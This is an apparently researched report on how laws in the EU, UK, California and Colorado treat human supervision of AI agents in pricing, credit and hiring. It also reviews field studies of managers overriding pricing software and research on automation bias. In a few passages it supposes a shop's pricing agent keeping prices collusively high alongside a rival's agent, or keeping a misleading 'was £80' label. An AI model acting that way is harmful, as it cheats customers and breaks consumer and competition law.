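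Insurers have more reason than banks to doubt whether the Act covers their models. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for the Actuarial Association of Europe, Hadjistyllis (2026) points out that the guidelines will determine whether the Act covers life and health insurance pricing models. Some insurers price with long-established statistical formulas, which may not count as AI systems.

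None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for all the uses described here. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The EU's lawmakers said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that providers need were late, as were the national authorities that will enforce the Act.

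The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the EU market or in use before 2 December 2027 from these duties until their design changes significantly after that date. If even one unit of a model meets that deadline, the exemption covers the whole model, so a bank that buys an existing scoring system in 2028 may not have to comply with the high-risk rules. However, vendors update AI agents often, and at some point an update will probably count as a significant change. A deployer that relies on the exemption should therefore ask its vendor to announce design changes in advance.

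For breaches of the high-risk duties, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendment extended this to somewhat larger companies known as small mid-caps. A recruitment agency with a turnover of €4 million could be fined at most €120,000. The Act can also apply to a British or American firm if it uses the system's output in the EU.

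### The right to ask for a person

Banks and employers in the EU already have to comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A decision is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment that involves no human.

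A business may take such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or she has explicitly consented. In the cases of contract and consent, she can demand that a human intervene, give her view and contest the decision. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules apply to firms of any size, so a shop with five employees is covered if it lets an agent reject job applicants.

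Small decisions, such as refusing a £40 refund, mostly fall outside Article 22 because they affect a person much less than a decision like refusing a mortgage. Ordinary shelf prices fall outside it too, but a personalised price could be covered if it is so high that it effectively bars someone from a product or service, an example given by European data protection authorities.

Since 20 November 2026, the revised Consumer Credit Directive has also given borrowers in the EU a right to human intervention whenever a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. They can ask for an explanation and for a review of both the assessment and the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22, this right does not depend on whether the software decided alone, so a lender that has an employee sign off each refusal must still offer the review.

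The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of Article 22. Since its provisions on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026, a business no longer needs a contract, consent or a specific law to let software make a significant decision alone. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, but its legitimate interests can now be enough. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The business must tell the affected person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

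Giving people a right to human review on request takes much less staff time than having a person approve every decision. Suppose a lender's agent handles 1,000 applications a month and refuses 300. Checking every application for ten minutes would take staff about 167 hours. If 15 refused applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the total is seven and a half hours. But no one checks the other 285 refusals, and some of those applicants may have been turned down by mistake without suspecting it. Review on request is therefore a weak way to find errors that affect everyone in the same group.

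The EU has stricter rules for people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Few other rules prohibit software from making the initial decision.

### California and Colorado from January 2027

American federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whatever technology they use, but no general federal law requires a person to make or review the decision. California and Colorado are due to fill part of this gap from 1 January 2027.

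*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' rules. California's rules apply to significant decisions about financial services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They bind only businesses that the state's privacy law covers, which have annual revenue above roughly $28 million or handle personal data on a large scale. Many lenders' decisions will be partly or wholly exempt, because the privacy law excludes information that federal financial-privacy law already covers.

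A California business must tell people before it uses automated decision-making technology on them, and must either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. It need offer neither for some hiring tools, provided they assess only the applicant's ability to do the job, work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate. Penalties under the state's privacy law are currently up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation was intentional, so a firm that wrongly processed 2,000 applicants could owe millions.

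California's rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a reviewer understands the software's output, examines it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A firm can therefore either let people opt out or appeal, or involve a qualified person in every decision.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers technology that makes, guides or assists a decision about a person, as long as the output has more than a trivial influence on the result. If a loan officer reads the agent's recommendation, studies the file and makes up her own mind, the system is probably outside California's rules, but Colorado's law covers it if the recommendation influenced her. The law excludes tools that a person uses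 solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A chatbot that condenses CVs may therefore be exempt, but one that scores them probably is not.

The Colorado law applies to organisations of any size and also covers insurance and essential government services. It extends to individual prices in these fields if they are likely to limit someone's access substantially. When a decision goes against a person, the deployer must explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

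This law replaces Colorado's better-known AI Act of 2024. The governor signed the repeal on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the older act was due to take effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law dropped the general duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, he must normally give a business 60 days to fix a violation before he sues.

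Even the start date is not entirely certain, because a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The detailed rules were still in draft in October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general's office had kept the January date and promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding. He is right, but the 60-day notice is in the statute and gives most businesses some protection.

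Human involvement therefore has different effects under different laws. If it is meaningful, it takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the British successor to that article, and California's rules. It does not exempt a system from the AI Act's high-risk duties, and it may not exempt one from Colorado's law. Firms covered by the first three sets of rules have an incentive to describe a quick click as human involvement.

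### The rules by type of decision

| Decision | Rule | Does the law require a person? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retail price, UK | Consumer law | No. The CMA recommends regular human checks | In force; guidance from 9 March 2026 |
| Ordinary retail price, EU | Consumer law | No | In force |
| Any price, EU and UK | Competition law | No. In the UK, the CMA suggests staff training and, in some cases, audits | In force; UK advice from 4 March 2026 |
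| Price set with shared software, California | AB 325 | No | 1 January 2026 |
| Personalised price, New York | Disclosure law | No, but the seller must display a notice | 10 November 2025 |
| Rent, New York | Ban on software that coordinates rents | No, and human approval does not lift the ban | 15 December 2025 |
| Refund, UK | Consumer law | No. The CMA recommends regular review of exchanges | In force; guidance from 9 March 2026 |
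| Credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, hiring, EU | AI Act | Yes, to oversee the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Significant decision by software alone, EU | GDPR Article 22 | Usually, if the person affected asks | 25 May 2018 |
| Consumer credit with automated assessment, EU | Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, if the borrower asks | 20 November 2026 |
| Suspending or closing a platform worker's account, EU | Platform Work Directive | Yes, to take the decision | 2 December 2026 |
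| Significant decision by software alone, UK | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Yes, if the person affected asks | 5 February 2026 |
| Lending, housing, education, jobs, healthcare, California | Rules on automated decision-making technology | Usually, unless the business offers an opt-out | 1 January 2027 |
| The same fields plus insurance and essential public services, Colorado | SB 26-189 | Yes, if the person asks after an adverse decision | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

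## What separates meaningful supervision from a rubber stamp?

A supervisor rubber-stamps an agent's output when she approves it without really examining it. From the outside this can look like careful supervision, because the system records the same click either way. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out what makes a person's involvement meaningful.

A firm can mistake a rubber stamp for meaningful supervision in good faith. When Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, asked employers about software that scores job applicants, most replied that it only supported decisions made by managers. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence often showed otherwise. Managers with many applications to get through looked closely at the high scorers and were unlikely to review the low scorers.

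In the ICO's example, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and shows a manager the candidate's answers. She was trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although a person clicked the button and the employer's written policy was sound. A green candidate may have received proper human consideration, so the same process can produce both kinds of decision.

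Rubber-stamping is not always illegal. The ICO lets employers either involve a person properly in each decision or automate openly with the safeguards the law then requires, such as a chance to contest the result. An employer that does neither gets into trouble, because rejected applicants get no real consideration and no safeguards.

### Three official tests

The AI Act divides the task between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the business that uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording. Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

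- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26(2) then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither duty is much use without the other. A well-designed stop button achieves little if the bank gives it to a trainee who is afraid to press it, and an experienced credit officer cannot interpret a score if the vendor's screen doesn't show the reasons for it.

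The Act leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff, provided that it follows the provider's instructions. It generally requires human confirmation of each result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must confirm the result before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers evidently chose not to require approval of every decision in credit or hiring.

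The British test is about individual decisions. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, a person is meaningfully involved if she:

- reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- is able to influence that outcome
- has the discretion and authority to change it
- has enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
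- takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks do not count as meaningful supervision because they leave some decisions unchecked. Designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before the system makes a decision about anyone.

This guidance is still a draft, dated 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator also plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that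 the regulator has been collecting evidence on AI agents for this code.

Some details may change, but employers would be unwise to wait. The ICO says token human oversight was not enough even under the old law.

Under California's shorter definition, the reviewer must understand the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. If any of these three parts is missing, the technology counts as substantially replacing human decision-making.

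| What the supervisor needs | EU AI Act | UK draft guidance | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output and be aware of automation bias | Understand its logic, outputs, limits and risks | Know how to interpret and use its output |
| Information | Tools for interpreting the output | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and any other relevant information |
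| Time | Not mentioned, though "support" could include it | Review before the decision takes effect, but no minimum time | Not mentioned, but she must analyse the output |
| Authority | Override the output or stop the system | Change the decision | Make or change the decision |
| Freedom from penalty | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The tests all require overseers to have knowledge, information and authority. They differ most in what they examine. For example, a bank whose staff monitor its lending agent well but don't consider each applicant could satisfy the AI Act and still be making solely automated decisions under the British test.

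The CMA's standard is even looser, since its "human in the loop" need only check the agent's work regularly. If a shop checked only a sample of an agent's decisions on job applications, the ICO would say that no person was meaningfully involved in the rest. A business that writes "human in the loop" in a policy should therefore state whether the person approves each decision or checks some of them later.

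### What goes wrong when something is missing

A supervisor who doesn't know how the system works can study every case and still miss the error. Suppose the kitchen shop's agent treats days when a kettle was out of stock as days when nobody wanted it. After a popular kettle sells out, the agent records a week without sales and recommends a lower price. The manager looks at the same sales figures and agrees. To catch the mistake, she would need to understand how the agent counts demand, as well as knowing about kettles.

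Reviewers also need information about the individual case. A recruiter may know that a scoring tool handles career breaks badly, but if her screen shows only "red", she cannot tell whether this candidate had one, so she can only accept the label or guess. The ICO and California both expect her to look at the material behind the output. In the ICO's example of good practice, the recruiter also has the CV, which contains facts the tool may not have used.

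The time a review needs is the easiest element to calculate, but managers seldom seem to do so. If 300 people apply for a job and reading each application fairly takes ten minutes, the recruiter needs 50 hours. If her employer gives her one four-hour afternoon, she has 48 seconds for each. She will probably spend most of that afternoon on the candidates the software liked, as the ICO's managers did. None of the three tests sets a minimum number of minutes, but an employer that allows 48 seconds for a ten-minute task is unlikely to convince anyone that she considered every application.

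A supervisor who finds a mistake but lacks the authority to correct it cannot stop it from taking effect. Her authority must also cover the specific decision she is reviewing. A manager who may change prices by up to 5% lacks the authority to correct a 40% error, which matters more than a small one.

None of the tests lists freedom from penalty, although authority is of little use without it. The pricing manager might have to write a paragraph to justify every override, while accepting a price takes one click. If she overrides the agent and sales fall, her director asks why, but if the agent's own price loses money, everyone blames the software. Even with full formal authority, she has good reasons not to use it. The words "support" and "discretion" in the European and British tests could be read to cover this, but a firm should address it explicitly.

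A manager's overrides should still be open to question. People override good recommendations too, and a manager who rejects prices out of habit costs the business money. The firm could ask her to briefly explain a sample of her acceptances as well as her overrides, so that both choices take similar effort. It should also avoid targets for how many cases she clears in an hour or how often she agrees with the agent.

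Even when all five elements are present, automation bias may lead the supervisor to miss errors. The AI Act's remedy, that she should stay aware of the bias, is rather weak. Experiments on reviewers are a better guide to how many errors she will catch.

The same needs arise when a person reviews a decision afterwards because someone has complained. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by LOTI, London's local government innovation office, with the law firm Shoosmiths, distinguishes between taking part in the original decision, which affects whether it was solely automated, and providing the review that the law requires. In both cases, LOTI advises, the review must be more than a token gesture. A lender's reviewer ought to go back to the applicant's payslips, because if she confirms a refusal after reading the agent's explanation and finding it well written, she has mostly checked the agent's prose.

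### Uber's fraud team

A Dutch case shows how a court may test a company's claim that people made the decisions. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers argued that these were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR and asked Uber to explain them. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that a specialist team then investigated and two employees had to agree before an account was closed.

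In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account, and the drivers appealed. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown the employees' involvement to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not established that anyone on the team spoke to the drivers before the decision, or made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. Losing access to the app affected the drivers seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, so the court ordered Uber to give them information about how it had reached the decisions.

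Uber lost this point because it could not show that its employees had investigated each case thoroughly. They may have done so, and the ruling does not establish that they were careless, but two signatures were not evidence of what the signatories knew and did. The court's concerns match the elements of the official tests quite well. Qualifications relate to knowledge, and a conversation with the driver would have given the team information the software lacked, such as an innocent reason for an odd route.

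The ruling does not require an interview in every case. A company may be unable to interview everyone its software flags, and warning a fraudster may help him hide the evidence. But a firm that decides without hearing from the person flagged needs some other proof that its staff looked beyond the software's alert.

### When everyone follows the score

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay loans, and sells them to banks and other businesses. After a lender received a negative report from SCHUFA and refused a woman a loan, she asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them because it considered this a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the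 decisions about her.

She complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse, which refused to act, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice answered that it can, if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

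The court reasoned that "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. According to the German court, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score, so the score largely determined the outcome. The judges also worried that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant could ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell her under the rules on automated decisions.

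The case then went back to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law validly permitted such scoring. The Court of Justice had expressed serious doubts that it did.

Having a person approve the result of an automated process may not change the process's legal character. If a bank's loan officer signs every refusal but almost never departs from the score, the company that produced the score may be the one making an automated decision. A vendor that scores job applicants for employers could face the same argument, although the court ruled only on credit scores. Such a vendor can no longer rely on a contract in which customers promise to make their own decisions, and needs to find out whether they do.

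The word "strongly" in the ruling remains vague. Suppose 300 applicants have low scores and the loan officers approve 90 of them after reading their files. The bank is using the score as one factor among several. If the officers approve only two, the score looks decisive. But a high rate of agreement is only a warning sign, because a careful officer with a very accurate score would also agree with it most of the time. What the officer looked at before agreeing is better evidence. The ruling came after the UK left the EU, so it does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

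### 500 prices in one click

The kitchen shop's manager opens a list of 500 new prices, scrolls through it for two minutes and clicks "approve all". Checking them properly, at half a minute each, would have taken more than four hours. No law required her to approve these prices, and her approval does not excuse the shop if one of them has a false "was £80" label.

Someone who approves a shop's 500 new prices with one click can still do a real review first. She might sort the list by size of change, open the 20 largest, check that nothing is priced below cost and compare the expected margin with last week's. That could take 15 minutes, and it would catch a mixer listed at a tenth of its price but miss an error of 4%. The shop should describe this as a check on the batch and not claim that she approved 500 prices.

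The answer is different for a list of 500 job applicants. Each applicant is entitled to an individual decision, and the recruiter can't use an average to check whether the agent has misread a particular CV. If she rejected applicants with a single click, the ICO would treat those decisions as solely automated, and her two minutes would not amount to the review and analysis that California requires. The same could apply to personalised prices. The ICO's draft lists dynamic pricing among the things that may significantly affect a person's choices, so 500 individual offers need more care than 500 shelf prices.

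### A reviewer who may only raise queries

A lender employs an analyst to read the applications that its AI agent refuses. She understands the scoring system and has the full file and plenty of time. When she thinks a refusal is wrong, she can query the team that runs the agent, but the refusal letter still goes out that evening and the team takes up to two weeks to answer.

She does not count under the British and Californian tests, however good her work is, because she cannot change the decision. Her queries could still reveal that the agent misreads the accounts of self-employed people, and the team could then correct it for future applicants, although those whose cases she queried in the meantime would have received the wrong decision. The lender could count this quality control as part of its oversight under the AI Act if someone else had the power to override and stop the agent.

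The lender could improve matters cheaply by holding the letter whenever the analyst queries an application, until a senior colleague has decided. A person with authority would then consider each queried application before the decision took effect. Applications she does not query are harder to classify. She reads them and her choice not to intervene affects the outcome, but she cannot approve a loan herself and nobody else sees the file. The lender would be safer giving her the power to approve loans. Otherwise it should offer every refused applicant the safeguards for automated decisions, much as the ICO advises firms to do when they cannot reliably tell which decisions have significant effects.

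The lender can also check whether her queries lead to changes. If she has raised 60 in a year and the team has changed nothing, either the agent is making excellent decisions or the team is ignoring her. Reopening ten of the files should show which.

### A supervisor who never sees a price

At a third business, the supervisor only sets limits. She tells the agent that a certain pan must cost between £40 and £60, that no price may rise more than 10% in a day, and that it must never advertise a reduction. The agent reprices every hour, and she never looks at the results.

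She has exercised real control, perhaps more than the manager with her 500 prices. No customer will ever pay £61, however badly the agent reasons, and the limit works at any hour. The ICO's draft recognises that some rules set in advance are human decisions. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and software turns the others away, the business made the decision, because the software evaluated nothing.

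But the agent chooses every price between £40 and £60. If it offers the pan to one shopper at £42 and to another at £58 because of their browsing histories, the supervisor chose neither price. Under the ICO's draft, setting up the system does not count as taking part in its individual decisions. If such a price had a significant effect on the shopper, the decision would be solely automated.

For ordinary shelf prices, limits are a sensible basis for supervision, as long as the supervisor also looks at what happens within them. An agent that keeps a pan at £60 for three months may have stopped competing with a rival's agent, and the limits may have been poor guesses. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems operate, so a supervisor who only sets limits would fail that duty even if every limit were well chosen.

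### Is she there to take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises a more basic objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can absorb blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When something fails, people hold the operator responsible even though she had little control over what the machine did, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

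One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because it showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. The operators misjudged the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Early accounts stressed their mistakes more than the misleading panel and poor training behind them. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected in bad weather, and the pilots abruptly had to fly by hand at a height where they rarely did so.

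A pricing manager is in less danger, but her position can be similar. Her employer asks her to supervise 96,000 prices a day, and when one of them causes a scandal, the log shows her name. The company blames human error and announces that it has retrained its staff. On this view, adding a person gives the firm somebody to discipline without making customers any safer.

Fines for misleading prices or unlawful automated decisions fall mainly on the business, and the ICO warns in *AdTech 3.0* that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work. This usually stops a company from using its manager as a legal shield, but it does not stop the company from dismissing her.

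Criminal liability can fall on the individual before the company. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators faulted her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers badly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Because the driver was partly to blame, the case supports Elish only on the narrower point that the driver and the company that designed her job did not bear the consequences equally.

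Good tests of human involvement give firms less to gain from appointing a powerless supervisor. Having a fraud team did not help Uber in Amsterdam, because the court considered what the employees could contribute. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, responsibility for a misleading control panel would also fall on the provider before the operator.

These protections are uneven, however. The ICO's test applies only to significant decisions about people, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that firms apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected in its comments on the draft guidance that it addresses "an extremely narrow area" of automated decision-making. No test applies to shelf prices, so a firm can appoint someone who supervises them in name only.

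Elish's argument is therefore strongest as a criticism of bad arrangements. It doesn't show that businesses should do without supervisors, because an unsupervised agent would leave customers worse protected and might shift the blame to whoever installed it. A firm can meet much of the objection by deciding beforehand who answers for what. The kitchen shop's manager can reasonably answer for the limits she set and the warnings she received. The owner should answer for how many people supervise the agent, and the vendor for a screen that hides what they need to see. No one can fairly hold the manager responsible for a single wrong price among 96,000 if nothing on her screen would have alerted her to it.

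## Do human supervisors catch an agent's mistakes?

Supervisors catch some mistakes, miss others and sometimes replace a good decision with a worse one. How well they do depends largely on whether they have information that the software lacks. Most of the evidence concerns people who supervised older software, such as forecasting tools, because researchers have only begun to study the supervision of AI agents. The field studies of pricing measure whether overrides made money but not whether they prevented unlawful prices.

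### Car parts that the software wanted to drop

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes a trial of overrides at an American car parts retailer. The retailer's software picked slow-selling products to remove from each store, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. To test whether the buyers' decisions were better than the software's, the retailer followed the overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

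Stores that followed buyers' overrides of the software were 5.77% less profitable, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The overrides raised profit by more than 23% on products that were new to the market, but most products were older, so the losses outweighed the gains.

The likely explanation is that the software has no sales history for a new part, while a buyer can ask the supplier about demand. Car dealers handle repairs under warranty and order parts from the same manufacturers that supply the retailer, so those manufacturers see demand before the retailer does. The buyer has no such advantage with a brake pad that has sold for ten years.

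The experiment covered a single retailer, and the buyers were deciding what to stock, not what to charge. Still, the explanation should apply to pricing too. The kitchen shop's manager has a good reason to override the agent on a new kettle if she has just spoken to its maker, but less reason to trust her instinct about a pan the shop has sold for years.

### Clearance prices at Zara

The fashion chain Zara introduced software that recommended clearance prices, but left the final decision to a manager for each country. Zara expected the managers to follow the recommendations because a pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8% and their bonuses grew with revenue, but many did not follow them in the winter sale of 2010. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca found in *Believing in Analytics* (2023) that managers accepted 61.0% of recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores,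 but only 46.4% in countries with franchised stores.

When managers deviated, they usually charged less than the software recommended. The median recommended price cut for a given week was zero, while the median cut that managers made was 19.9%. They seem to have kept to an old rule of thumb of cutting the price whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The software recommended prices to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some shirts unsold. The probability that a manager would deviate rose by about one percentage point for each extra week the stock was likely to last.

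Workload had mixed effects. When they had more prices to set, managers of Zara's own stores overrode the software more often, while franchise managers overrode it slightly less often. A business therefore can't assume that busy supervisors will always approve decisions without checking them. They may also fall back on habits that simplify their work.

Zara later changed the managers' screen twice. It first added a score for revenue, which had no measurable effect. It then showed each manager's score from the previous year next to the current one, and franchise managers' acceptance rate rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the other managers' rate. Managers apparently found the score useful once they had something to compare it with.

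Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment, and something else may have affected the franchises at the same time. The study also measured how often managers followed the software, not how much each override earned, and some of the overrides may have been sound.

### Hotel managers who seldom changed a price

A supervisor can also fail by doing too little. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels whose managers received price recommendations from an outside company. The managers changed the price for a given room and date about once a month, although the recommendation changed four times as often.

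When they did change a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time. The share rose to 95% when the recommended price had moved by more than 10% of the current price, although one might expect supervisors to check large changes most carefully. The interface probably contributed, because they could accept a set of recommendations with one click but had to open several screens to enter a different price.

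The economists fitted these data with a model in which paying attention takes managers time and effort. They concluded that managers often had access to accurate information of their own but rarely used it. Compared with never changing prices, the managers' pricing reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2%. Letting the software set every price would have reduced those losses by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that improvement would have come from changing prices more often.

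The model also implies that the software exaggerated its recommended price changes. If its data supported a £10 rise, it would recommend about £12, because a bigger change was more likely to get a busy manager to act. A manager who followed the recommendation exactly would charge too much. This is a risk whenever a vendor knows that its customers are slow to respond.

These figures are estimates from a model of past bookings, and no one tested them by letting the software set prices at the nine hotels. They are therefore weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

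### Zalando's two trials

The most direct evidence on price overrides comes from the online fashion retailer Zalando. Its software sets a discount from 0% to 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who know the fashion market well, can override the software, but only to lower a price, and they set the same discount in every country. Pricing managers approve these overrides in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the total discount fits the country's targets but don't examine individual prices.

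*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which Zalando secretly blocked overrides for randomly chosen groups of products. The smaller one covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. To limit the risk, it included only the half of overrides that Zalando's software predicted would be worse for the profit margin. The larger one covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override in the selected groups.

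| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse half by prediction | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| All | +14% | −39% | −38% | No clear change |

The larger experiment's figures cover products that the managers had tried to discount. The 237% increase in profit looks so large partly because profit was probably low to begin with, as some of the discounted products were losing money.

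The average result of the larger experiment combined two opposite effects. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, although that increase could be due to chance. The managers could spot a trend that the software had missed, but a single discount for all countries ignored local differences in demand. Zalando would probably earn most by accepting some overrides and rejecting others, and it could use its own predictions to tell them apart reasonably well.

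Two weeks is a short time in fashion, since a coat left unsold in January may need an even larger discount in March. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando. Managers could only cut prices, so the experiments don't show how well they would have corrected prices that were too low.

Some human pricing errors may come from inconsistency rather than ignorance. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, by Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, describes an aluminium retailer that gave each salesperson price recommendations from a model of that person's own past pricing. Huelden and colleagues report that the recommendations increased profits, although the model was based only on the salespeople's own pricing.

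Overrides also affect later prices. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a new theoretical analysis, points out that an override changes the sales data the software learns from. If the kitchen shop's manager keeps cutting the price of a kettle, the agent gets no data on how many would have sold at the higher price.

### A profitable price can still be illegal

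None of these studies tested whether supervisors notice unlawful prices, and a system that judges overrides by profit could make such prices more likely to stay in place. If the kitchen shop's manager removed the false "was £80" claim that was helping to sell so many pans, software like Zalando's would predict a loss of profit and block her override.

Collusion creates the same problem. If the agent and a rival's agent are both keeping the price of a mixer at £60 when competition would bring it down to £50, a manager who cuts the price may lose the shop money for weeks, and the sales figures would make her override look like a mistake. A shop that filters overrides by predicted profit should therefore allow any that a manager makes for legal reasons, and ask her to state the reason.

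A manager whose overrides never increase profit might still be worth her salary if she prevents one large fine. The pricing studies can't show how likely she is to prevent one.

### Why reviewers stop looking

Research on automation bias began long before AI agents, with people such as pilots who monitored automatic equipment. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this work and found that people followed wrong advice from the machine (errors of commission) and missed problems because the machine had not flagged them (errors of omission). Both experts and beginners made these errors. Monitoring suffered most when people had other tasks at the same time, as a shop's pricing manager usually does.

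Reliable software can make this worse, because checking it is usually a waste of time. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the problem with simple mathematics. A recruiter scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Reading an application carefully always reveals the right answer, but the effort takes some amount, say 0.1, off her score.

If the software's advice leaves her 85% sure, her expected score is 0.85 if she doesn't read and 0.9 if she does, so she reads and gets the decision right. If better software leaves her 95% sure, reading would lower her expected score from 0.95 to 0.9, so she skips it and is wrong one time in twenty. The better software has led to worse decisions, although she behaved sensibly both times. In general, she reads only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between the deduction for reading and one minus that deduction,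 here between 0.1 and 0.9.

To keep the mathematics simple, Dell'Acqua made the unrealistic assumption that careful reading always reveals the truth. The problem disappears if the software is useless, because the recruiter then reads everything, or if it is perfect, because there are no mistakes for her to catch.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They had to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, which he knew from an international test of adult skills. Some recruiters worked alone, and others received advice from an AI whose approximate accuracy they knew. Recruiters with a more accurate AI put in less effort and did worse at assessing applicants than those with a less accurate one. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect.

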